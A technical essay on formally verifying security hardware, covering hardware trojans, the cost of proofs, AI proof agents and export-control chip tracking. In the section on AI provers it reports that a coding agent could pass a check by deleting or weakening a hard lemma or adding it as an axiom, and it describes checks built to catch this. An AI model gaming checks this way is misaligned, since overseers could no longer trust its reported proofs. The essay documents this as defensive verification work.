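Designers could include this adversary by having the processor encrypt each block of memory differently every time it writes the block, and store an authentication tag that also covers a counter. If the chip protects the counters, designers could prove that the processor rejects altered or old data, except with negligible probability, even when an adversary limited only by computing power can read and change everything on the memory wires. This protection takes extra memory and time, and it wouldn't hide which addresses the processor uses.

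The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory and relies instead on having the memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. To read data from the wires between the memory chips and the GPU, an operator would have to open the package without stopping the GPU from working. This is probably much harder than attaching a device to a server's memory, but nobody can use the RTL to prove how hard it is.

### Chips altered in manufacture

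Suppose an accelerator's memory gate has been proven never to grant a tenant access to addresses outside the tenant's range. Someone then adds a circuit that grants every request once it sees a secret 64-bit number. Malicious additions like this are called hardware trojans. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, describes them as having a trigger that rarely fires and a payload that does the harm.

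Testing is very unlikely to hit the secret number that triggers the trojan. If a supplier added the trojan to the RTL, the proof would fail and the solver would find the trigger. If someone added it while turning the RTL into a gate list, an equivalence check between the two could expose it. But if the foundry adds it, the manufactured chip is no longer the circuit described by the RTL, so the chip leaks even though the theorem about the RTL remains true.

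Behnam thinks attackers tend to choose the design stage because it doesn't require access to a foundry. Some tools search design files for logic that tests never activate or that rarely affects an output. One of them, FANCI, estimates how much each signal affects the outputs and flags the weak ones. Researchers then built trojans called DeTrust, which spread the trigger over several clock cycles to escape this kind of search. Proving a specific security property doesn't depend on what suspicious logic looks like, but it catches only trojans that break that property. None of these methods can detect changes made after the design files go to the foundry.

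To check a finished chip, engineers can remove its layers one at a time, photograph each layer under a microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout. This can reveal added gates or wires, but it destroys the chip. It can also miss changes that don't affect the visible shapes, such as altering the impurities that make a transistor work.

Since nobody can use a chip after this inspection, the inspector has to work with samples. If a fraction $p$ of the chips are altered and the inspector picks $n$ of them at random from a large batch, the chance of missing every altered chip is

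$(1-p)^n$

If every chip is altered, one sample is enough, provided the inspection reliably detects the alteration. If 1% are altered, the inspector needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, 300 samples will miss it about 97% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who changes the foundry's masks, which affects every chip made with them, but poorly against someone who swaps a few chips on their way to a particular customer.

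Engineers can also compare the power use or timing of chips without destroying them. This lets them check every chip, but they need a chip they already trust for comparison, and a small trojan can be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between chips.

### Which physical adversaries admit a theorem

A theorem is possible when the model can state the attacker's limit in terms of the circuit or the data crossing its boundary.

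| Adversary | Possible theorem | What still needs an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Causes at most $k$ faults | The chip raises an alert or gives the right outputs | How many gates one disturbance affects |
| Reads at most $d$ wires | The readings don't depend on the secret | How much a real power measurement reveals |
| Controls the memory wires | The processor rejects altered or old data, if it has the right protection | Whether an attacker can get past the package |
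| Opens the package and changes the circuit | None for an attacker who can make any change | Equipment, skill and the chance of destroying the chip |
| Alters chips at the foundry | None about an uninspected chip | The chance that sampling and inspection miss the change |

A larger $k$ or $d$ increases safety, but the proof takes more computation and the circuit needs more hardware. Tollec, Jan and Couroussé say that follow-up projects are now working on several faults at once and on more complex processors, and that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is evaluating formal methods for its analysis of OpenTitan.

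Estimates of what an attack costs can go out of date, as happened with the Xbox's unencrypted bus. Earlier research put the cost of equipment for intercepting server memory traffic at around $170,000, far more than the TEE.fail researchers needed to spend.

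## Specifications, proof effort and proofs written by AI

Many theorems that engineers want about servers are still unproved, often because of cost. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the seL4 verification cost about five times as much as good ordinary embedded software engineering, but less than traditional high-assurance certification. Five times the ordinary cost is affordable for a small kernel that many products share. For larger systems, affordability depends on how fast the cost grows with size.

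### The square law

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, studied 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of different definitions in it, and compared this with the number of lines needed to prove it. Within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The same group had already found that the hours people spend on a proof grow in proportion to its length. If $n$ is the size of the specification, the effort is therefore about

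$E = c\,n^2$

where $c$ varies a lot between projects.

One plausible reason is that the parts of a specification interact. If a kernel has 10 operations and 10 invariants, engineers must show that each operation preserves each invariant, which takes 100 small proofs. With 100 of each, it takes 10,000.

The evidence for the law is good for a few large projects and weaker beyond them. Matichuk and colleagues ignored definitions that appear in a statement but aren't used in its proof, and in most cases the pattern is much weaker without this correction. A planner who hasn't written the proof yet has to guess which definitions to ignore. A later study of about 200 articles in the archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50, although software-verification articles fitted best. Klein and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that the size of lemma statements tracks the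 size of a whole specification. The law is also limited to proofs that people write in a proof assistant. It doesn't predict how long a model checker will take on a circuit, because a small multiplier can be harder to check than a whole processor.

The law explains why engineers should distrust a popular measure, lines of proof per line of code. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out that a ratio is meaningful only if the two quantities grow in proportion. The first seL4 proof had about 24 lines of proof per line of C. Specification size and code size grow together in seL4, so under the law a component one-tenth as large should need only about 2.4 lines of proof per line of C with the same tools and skill. A company that advertises a ratio of 3 for a small driver may have no better method than the seL4 team had in 2009.

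### Splitting a system into parts

A system with ten times the specification costs $c(10n)^2 = 100\,cn^2$, or a hundred times as much. Engineers can reduce this by dividing the system. If they split a specification of size $n$ into $k$ equal parts and verify each part separately, the total is

$k \cdot c\left(\dfrac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \dfrac{c\,n^2}{k}$

Splitting the system into ten independent parts would therefore reduce the hundredfold effort to tenfold. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the specifications of the parts almost certainly add up to more than the original. Each one must also state what its part requires from neighbouring parts and what it guarantees to them.

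Suppose a specification has 1,000 definitions, and each part needs 5 extra definitions for every other part. With $c=1$, the undivided proof takes $1{,}000^2$, or 1 million, units of effort. Ten fully independent parts would take 100,000. With the extra definitions, each of the ten parts has $100 + 9 \times 5 = 145$ definitions, and the total is about 210,000, still far less than for the undivided proof. If the engineers split the system into 50 parts, each part has $20 + 49 \times 5 = 265$ definitions, and the total is about 3.5 million, more than three times the effort of the undivided proof.

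Some systems are also hard to divide into parts that engineers can verify separately. Heiser says that seL4 has little internal modularity because a minimal kernel contains only functions that depend heavily on each other. LionsOS, the operating system built on seL4, is much easier to divide. Most components in its example system have fewer than 500 lines and run as separate programs. Engineers can verify each component alone because seL4 enforces the interfaces between them. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027. The units of a GPU share caches and memory, so engineers would have to prove that the units are separate before they could divide a proof in this way.

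### Where verified systems have failed

A verified system can still have bugs if the assumptions behind its proof don't hold. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines. Jones (2017) quotes their abstract in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. It reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results to clients. All 16 came from violations of assumptions on which the verified parts relied.

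*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified code. Nine were in code without proofs. One of these nine, a mix-up over byte order between versions of the code for different processors, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, later raised the count to sixteen across six projects. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) sorts them into unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. It also criticises Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the proof language F*.

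The faults in both cases fall into the same four groups.

| Fault | Distributed systems, 2017 | Cryspen's libraries, 2026, according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Promises too little or too much | Incorrect formal specifications |
| Wrong assumption | False beliefs about unverified parts, such as the operating system | Unsound axioms |
| Unverified surrounding code | The layer that connects verified code to the network and disk | Nine of the first thirteen vulnerabilities |
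| Faulty tool | Scripts that run the verifier and print its results | Gaps in Hax |

A specification can be wrong because it is too weak. Suppose a client asks a replicated counter to add 1, gets no reply, and sends the request again. If the specification doesn't forbid running the same request twice, the counter may go up by 2 and the proof will still be valid. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the 2017 paper, gives this kind of repeated request as an example.

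A wrong assumption can do more damage, because if it contradicts the other axioms, a prover can derive any statement from them, including "this code is correct". Contradictory axioms are one way to get a false proof past a sound checker. A faulty script can have a similar effect if it prints "verified" after the verifier has crashed, because the engineers then believe they have a proof when they don't.

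The verifiers have a reasonable reply to much of this. Faria (2017), answering Jones under the same title, quotes another passage from the 2017 paper, in which the researchers report spending more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols themselves and finding none. Cryspen similarly claimed of its own libraries in February 2026 that "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes and disputes that claim.

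Part of this dispute is about words. If code exactly matches a wrong specification, Cryspen can truthfully say that the proof did its job, and Kobeissi can truthfully say that the verified code has a bug. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, places four of the thirteen vulnerabilities inside the verified boundary. According to the post, proofs are checked for 58.4% of Cryspen's deployed code for ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers. Customers who read that the code is "formally verified" would probably expect a number closer to 100%.

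Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) points to the longer record of HACL*, an older library. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified source, and the result also includes 1,800 lines of C stubs. Cryspen acknowledges several bugs in nine years of use. Verification has also exposed errors in other people's code. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes how his team found KyberSlash, a timing leak in several widely used implementations of the same kind of key exchange. Their method forbids certain operations on secret values, including division, whose duration can depend on the numbers involved. The code they were verifying divided a secret number, so it failed the check. Bhargavan notes that this method doesn't stop leaks that a compiler or processor introduces.

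### What AI systems can prove

Large language models have begun to take over the most laborious part of this work, which is proving statements that someone else has formulated. Progress on seL4 was slow at first, with GPT-4 proving on average 27.06% of 340 selected theorems in an early study.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 explanations of individual proof steps from seL4, leaving out every step from the test theorems. Given a theorem and the relevant definitions and lemmas, the model writes a complete proof and explains each step. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proofs. The model is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, so the company can keep its designs private.

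*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for a proof one step at a time. A small model suggests several next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system repairs it where possible, for example by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with a similar one that does. Other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, so the system can abandon a branch with a false goal. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a different seL4 benchmark, on which an earlier system had proved 88 out of 1,077. Working with the system reduced experts' proof writing by 71.1% on average.

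He et al. also asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove one seL4 theorem without this machinery. The human proof has three steps, but both models failed, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused a tactic specific to the project and cited lemmas that don't exist.

A newer model with better feedback has done far better, though on different proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which was specialised for proofs. The agent receives one lemma, reads the files it needs and writes a proof. If the proof assistant rejects the proof, the agent gets the failing line and the remaining goal, and tries again up to 30 times.

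The main target was Iris, the framework for concurrent programs that AWS uses for the locks in its isolation engine. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. The hardest lemma needed 28 retries, and the whole run took about 380 hours of model time.

| System | Statements to prove | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 660 seL4 theorems | 51.67% |
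| Zhang and colleagues' model | 451 theorems from three security projects | 53.88% |
| He and colleagues' search | An seL4 benchmark | Up to 77.6% |
| AutoRocq | Conditions generated from test programs | 30.9% |
| Kan and colleagues' agent | 4,257 lemmas from Iris | All |
| Kan and colleagues' agent | 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries | All |
| Kan and colleagues' agent | 318 lemmas about regular languages | All |
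| Kan and colleagues' agent | 72 lemmas in Lean | All |

The rows use different theorems, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, which has the lowest rate partly because a tool generated its goals from program code. Such goals often contain many conditions about number ranges that have little to do with the proof. AutoRocq also proved 12 lemmas about memory-management code in the Linux kernel.

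Iris's proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut off the agent's access to the network and to old versions of the files. They report that, apart from trivial cases, its proofs differ from the originals. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence because nobody had proved them in Lean before, although proofs of much the same mathematics exist in Rocq.

The second caveat is that experts had already done some of the hardest thinking by finding the right definitions, breaking the theory into thousands of small lemmas, and making sure each one was true. An engineer starting on new firmware has no such list of lemmas. The agent also did better when the lemmas were smaller. The Lean version uses 72 lemmas for what the Rocq version states in 49, and the agent's success rate at the first attempt was 90.3% in Lean and 75.5% in Rocq.

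If AI reduces the effort of proving, it lowers $c$ in the square law, but none of these studies tests whether it also changes the exponent. If the exponent stays the same, a hundredfold reduction in $c$ would let the same effort cover a specification ten times as large.

### Why an untrusted prover is acceptable

Language models make confident mistakes, which would normally disqualify them from security work. They are acceptable here because a small, separate program checks every proof. If $\pi$ is a proof and $T$ is the theorem it is supposed to establish, a sound checker guarantees that

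$\mathrm{check}(\pi, T) = \text{accept} \ \Rightarrow\ T \text{ follows from the axioms}$

This guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote $\pi$. As with proof-carrying code, the author could be a professor, a careless student, a language model or an attacker, because a bad prover can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

The guarantee does depend on $T$ and the axioms, so the prover must not be able to change them. Kan and colleagues found that checking the file alone isn't enough when an agent can edit it freely. The agent can delete a difficult lemma or replace it with an easier one, and the file will still pass. For example, the lemma "every word is zero when the host can read the memory" becomes trivially true and useless if the agent adds the condition "if the memory has no words".

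Their system therefore compares the lemmas before and after each attempt. It rejects a proof if the agent has changed or removed its target, used the command that accepts a lemma without proof, or added the goal as an axiom. The agent also can't import new files. These checks are simple programs, but they belong to the trusted computing base along with the proof checker.

### Inventing invariants

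In all four studies of AI provers, a person or another tool supplied the goal. To verify a new system, somebody also has to invent its invariants. Tu and colleagues list loop invariants among the things that still take significant manual effort.

A checker can judge a suggested invariant as strictly as it judges a proof. Take the wiping controller, whose counter $c$ records how many of the $N$ words it has cleared. An AI system that is asked for the missing condition during the *wipe* phase might suggest:

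- "The first $c+1$ words are zero." This fails immediately, because at $c=0$ the first word may still hold the tenant's data.
- "$c$ is at most $N$." This is true and every step preserves it, but it doesn't imply that the memory is clean when the host gets access.
- "The first $c$ words are zero." This passes all the checks.

The first two suggestions use some computer time but do no harm, so an AI system can try thousands of invariants, as IC3 does for circuits, without anyone having to trust it.

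### Writing the specification

Suppose the AI system also writes the property that the invariant has to imply, as "when the host can read the memory, $c = N$". A controller that counts to $N$ without clearing anything satisfies this property, although the property sounds like "the wipe has finished". The checker will accept a correct proof because it can't compare the property with what the engineer meant. Heiser makes the general point that people's expectations of a specification are informal, so no proof can show that the specification meets all of them.

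Engineers can still catch some errors in a long specification by proving short properties about it. Klein and colleagues recommend this because large programs have large specifications, while a property such as integrity has a much shorter description that a person can read carefully. If an AI system wrote a 5,000-line specification of an accelerator's firmware, a reviewer could insist on a proof that the specification never lets one tenant write to another's memory. This method would miss errors that don't violate any of the chosen properties.

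Another way to test a specification is to try it on deliberately faulty designs, which engineers call mutants. A good specification of the controller should reject a mutant that skips the last word, one that opens the memory early and one that clears nothing. The property "$c = N$" accepts the third, so it is too weak.

*Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants, which are copies of a circuit with a fault added, to judge verification plans written by AI models. Each plan lists steps that reset the circuit, set its inputs, wait, and state what the outputs should be. A plan is a test rather than a proof, but writing one still requires the model to specify correct behaviour. The researchers prepared 31 small circuits and 124 mutants, four per circuit, with faults such as a missing permission check or a lock that doesn't stay locked. A useful plan passes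 on the correct circuit and fails on the mutants.

They first ran a simple generator that uses no AI. It caught 36 mutants with 32-step plans, 75 with 64-step plans and 78 with 128-step plans. Going from 64 to 128 steps caught only three more, so the other 46 seem to need tests aimed at the security property.

The AI experiment was meant to compare four kinds of prompt to see whether security information helps models write better plans. In the first run, the AI provider rejected the first eight requests because of a formatting error, and no model produced an answer. The second run made all 1,860 planned calls to three models. The provider accepted 1,857 of the answers as correctly formatted, but only 9 passed the validator of the program that was supposed to execute them.

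The program enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that nobody had given the models, and the researchers' own sample answer broke it too, so this result is not evidence that the models were bad at the task. Xiao and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the prompts. They excluded a later follow-up because its records were incomplete, and they have not yet made the comparison they are planning. The run does show that a format check establishes little, since 1,848 answers had the right form but could not be used.

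Reusing properties that people have already reviewed is less ambitious than generating new ones. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (Jayden Rogers and colleagues, 2024) collects properties for four open designs and labels each by the kind of weakness it detects. Engineers can use the collection as a list of mistakes to rule out, and researchers can compare generated properties with it. But each property refers to signals in a particular design. To use one on another chip, an engineer has to find the matching signals and decide whether the property still means the same thing there. A checker can't confirm that decision.

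## What compute providers are asked to certify

Governments and chipmakers have also begun to write specifications for compute providers, but in ordinary English. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls on chips. Days later, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have ended up in a country such as China.

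Both measures respond to diversion, in which someone legally buys chips for use in one country and they end up in another. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Bloomberg found NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had first gone to a customer in Malaysia.

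### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) made it generally available in May. Each server runs a small program, the agent, that reads data such as temperatures, power use and errors, and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. The agent's source code is public, and NVIDIA says the agent changes nothing on the server.

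The agent also uses attestation to check the GPU's firmware and configuration, once a day or on demand. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, rather than a verifier in the tenant's virtual machine, compares the signed measurements with the expected values and returns pass or fail.

According to NVIDIA, the attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so its owners get the monitoring but not the firmware check.

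The agent runs on the provider's server, so a dishonest provider can change it. This doesn't matter much for the firmware measurements, because altering a signed measurement invalidates the signature. But NVIDIA doesn't describe signatures for the rest of the data. Publishing the agent's source lets customers see what it collects, though it doesn't show NVIDIA that a particular server is running the published version.

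NVIDIA says attestation gives independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A valid signature and matching hashes support the claim that firmware is authentic and unmodified, but not that it operates as intended, since firmware that NVIDIA shipped with a bug still passes. The confirmation also isn't fully independent, because NVIDIA supplies the expected values. Intel offers a verifier that its customers can run without sending evidence to NVIDIA's service, but the verifier still gets the expected values from that service.

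NVIDIA has explained much less about location. Customers can group servers that are in the same place, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* describes the location data as approximate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said how it will verify location during audits or when the requirement begins. If the service relied on a server's internet address, a provider in Shanghai could route the agent's traffic through a computer in Kuala Lumpur.

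NVIDIA also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, but this figure doesn't measure how well the software would work against a provider trying to deceive it. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing.

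### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Her unnamed sources said that the Act and two related measures had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

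Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and the amendment lists three kinds of mechanism.

| Mechanism | Evidence | How a dishonest owner might cheat |
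|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | An inspector counts the chips | Bring chips in before a visit and move them afterwards |
| Periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company or another that the Secretary considers reliable | The company states that it has accounted for every chip | Make a false statement |
| Ping-based location checks | A chip's timed replies to a trusted "landmark" server | Copy the chip's key to a computer near the server |

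The Secretary may also accept any other mechanism that gives "significant confidence". An "attestation" here is a company's statement about its inventory and needn't involve a signature from the chip. For a US-headquartered company, the Secretary must first determine that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips.

The June version says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Secretary therefore has no duty to require either, but the text doesn't expressly forbid it. Location checks would probably have to use the keys and physical protection that chips already have. New firmware could come with a proof, but the circuit it runs on would not change.

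The text comes closest to an adversary model in its plan for later improvements. Within two years, the Secretary would have to assess methods that prevent tampering, including the estimated cost of defeating them "at-scale". The adversary is therefore limited by money, which is the hardest kind of limit to formalize in a theorem.

The text excludes CPUs and network switches. This is reasonable if the aim is to count GPUs, but tenants who run confidential workloads on a GPU rely on the host CPU's attestation keys.

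### Arguments for and against the Act

Supporters and opponents disagree about how much diversion there is. In a June letter, Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Senate Banking Committee, cited recent indictments to dispute NVIDIA's claim that there was no evidence of diversion (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). More recently, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), NVIDIA said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has.

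They also disagree about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said of the safeguards, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

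NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it much harder to argue that checking compute providers is infeasible. Critics can still fairly call the tool untested, because nobody has publicly shown that it can catch a provider that wants to cheat.

Another concern is lost exports. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the Act with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He warns that customers might similarly turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* expect mandatory tracking to discourage exports.

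The satellite case is a warning, but the burden would depend on the mechanism. A software check costs far less than a redesigned chip. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that pinging was the cheapest option. The June version also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they would unduly harm American competitiveness.

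*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports NVIDIA's argument that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips. A location check is a weaker measure and less dangerous, because it only has to respond to a query. But its code still accepts messages from outside and uses a secret key, which an error could expose. The code is also small and clearly specified, which makes it a good candidate for a proof.

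Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The Act's text requires only "periodic" inspections, and a provider that knows the date of one can borrow chips for the day. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, was reading the version that a House committee passed in March, but the June version uses the same word.

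### What a 10-millisecond reply shows

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a chip a random number $N$ at time $t_0$. The chip signs $N$ with its private key $K$, and the signature arrives back at time $t_1$. No signal can travel faster than light, so if $d$ is the distance to the chip and $c$ is the speed of light,

$2d \le c\,(t_1 - t_0)$

For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, this gives

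$d \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 300{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.010\ \text{s} = 1{,}500\ \text{km}$

The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the reply can't have come from Hainan or the mainland further north. A landmark server in Bangkok, about 800 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 5 ms to rule China out. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the border, so the limit there would be 1 ms.

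Honest chips have to be much closer than these limits suggest, because light travels at about 200,000 km/s in ordinary optical fibre and cables rarely follow a straight line. If a chip is 600 km away and the cable is 900 km long, the signal's 1,800 km round trip takes 9 ms. The chip then has only 1 ms to produce its signature.

It is safer to build more landmark servers and subtract nothing for the time the chip takes to sign. If the server subtracted the normal signing time, say 5 ms, an owner who found a way to make the chip sign in 1 ms would gain 4 ms, enough to hide the chip another 600 km away.

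An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive before light could. A late reply may therefore just mean that the network was busy. An early one is strong evidence, provided that only this chip could have signed $N$. There are several ways for this condition to fail:

- The owner extracts $K$ and puts it in a small computer near the server. That computer passes every check while the chip works in another country.
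- The server's numbers are predictable. The owner then collects signatures in advance and ships the chip away. With one check a day, five years of checks need only about 1,800 signatures.
- The key is in a separate part of the board, and the owner removes that part and leaves it behind.

The timing proves that something holding $K$ was within 1,500 km. Showing that this was the chip also requires an argument that $K$ can't leave the chip, which depends on the firmware, the circuit and the package. Engineers could prove this for the firmware and circuit, as Knox and Parfait do for small signing devices, but not for the package.

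Whoever holds a diverted chip can also disconnect it from the monitored network, and the landmark server then stops getting replies. The regulator knows that a chip is missing but not where it is, and the holder can keep using the chip.

### When the certifying party owns the chip

A tenant may reasonably accept that confidential computing's threat model excludes physical attacks if the provider is a large company that would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one customer's data. Under export controls, however, the provider makes the claim to a regulator, and a dishonest provider may earn a lot from making a false one.

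The owner also has unusual freedom as an attacker. It can buy spare chips to practise on, keep a machine offline for months, and destroy several chips before one attack succeeds. The equipment for an attack can be cheap, as the attacks on server memory buses showed.

We can connect the Act's question about cost to what a proof contributes. Let $F$ be the cost of developing an attack, $v$ the cost of carrying it out on each chip, and $g$ the profit from diverting one chip. Attacking $n$ chips pays if

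$F + nv < ng$

Suppose $F$ is $1 million and $g$ is $10,000. If a firmware bug lets ordinary software read the key, $v$ is almost zero, and the attack pays off after about 100 chips. If the owner has to open each package in a laboratory for $8,000, the attack pays off after 500 chips. If opening the package costs more than $10,000 or usually destroys the chip, the attack never pays off, however many chips the owner has.

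Proving the firmware correct rules out the case where $v$ is close to zero, provided the proof's assumptions hold. It can't determine the cost of the laboratory attack, which someone has to measure by attempting it. The calculation also assumes that every chip has its own key. An attacker who stole a manufacturer's key used to authenticate all chips could imitate any number of them.

A regulator that relies on Fleet Intelligence must also trust NVIDIA. NVIDIA runs the service that determines whether a GPU passes, and it earns money from the providers it checks. BIS could reduce this dependence by operating its own landmark servers and checking the signatures itself, though it would still need NVIDIA's certificates to know which keys belong to real chips.

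### What certification schemes accept as evidence

Governments and industry groups already certify security hardware, mostly using documents, tests and expert review. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, comes closest to requiring a full proof. The vendor states which threats the product should resist and lists any assumptions about where it will be used. An approved laboratory then evaluates the product at one of seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

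From EAL6 upwards, the vendor has to write a formal model of the security policy and prove that the modelled product can't reach an insecure state. At EAL7, it must also write formal specifications of the product's interfaces and high-level design, and prove that the two correspond. Even EAL7 requires only a written mapping between the design and the code or circuit, which the laboratory reviews, and not a formal proof that they match. seL4's proof goes further because it covers the code.

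At EAL6 and EAL7, the same standard also requires the laboratory to try to break the product and score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it took. A product passes if it resists attackers with "high attack potential." Makers of smart-card chips often seek this test even for products certified at lower levels. The result is an estimate that depends on the laboratory's skill, but it covers attackers who open the package, which a proof can't.

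FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt data. At Level 4, the highest of its four levels, the module must erase its keys when it detects an attempt to break in, and it must withstand abnormal voltages, abnormal temperatures and deliberately induced faults. Developers also have to document what must be true before and after each function runs. These statements resemble the contracts that AWS proves about its isolation engine, but the standard doesn't require a machine-checked proof of them. Its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, required a formal model of the security policy at the highest level.

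The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a firmware review scheme called S.A.F.E. The vendor shows its source code in confidence to an independent security company, which publishes a short signed report listing the remaining problems and the hash of the firmware it reviewed. A customer can compare this hash with the one in a machine's attestation report to check that the machine is running the reviewed firmware. The scheme does not require a formal proof.

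A regulator could combine these kinds of evidence without waiting for a proof about a whole accelerator. For a location check, it could ask for a proof about the code that handles the key, a laboratory attack on the chip's package, and a signed report connecting the proof to a firmware hash.

### Limits on what the chips do

A chip's location does not determine who can use it over the internet. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data-centre operator may also need a licence if it starts supplying those companies with significant computing power from chips it already has.

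No measurement inside a GPU can show where a customer has its headquarters. The GPU can sign a statement about which program it ran, and perhaps for how long, but the provider supplies the customer's name. If a Chinese company rents through a shell company in Singapore, every signature will be valid, but the claim about where the customer is based will be false. Investigators need contracts and payment records to find this out.

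Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before coming online. Part of this rule is easy to state formally:

$\mathrm{running}(t) \Rightarrow \exists\, l:\ \mathrm{valid}(l) \wedge t \le \mathrm{expiry}(l)$

The requirement that a chip run only while it holds a valid, unexpired licence is a safety property, so engineers could prove it with an invariant. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back, and the proof would have to cover every way of starting the chip, including debug modes. A licence check would also be a kind of kill switch, so NVIDIA's objection to kill switches would fully apply.

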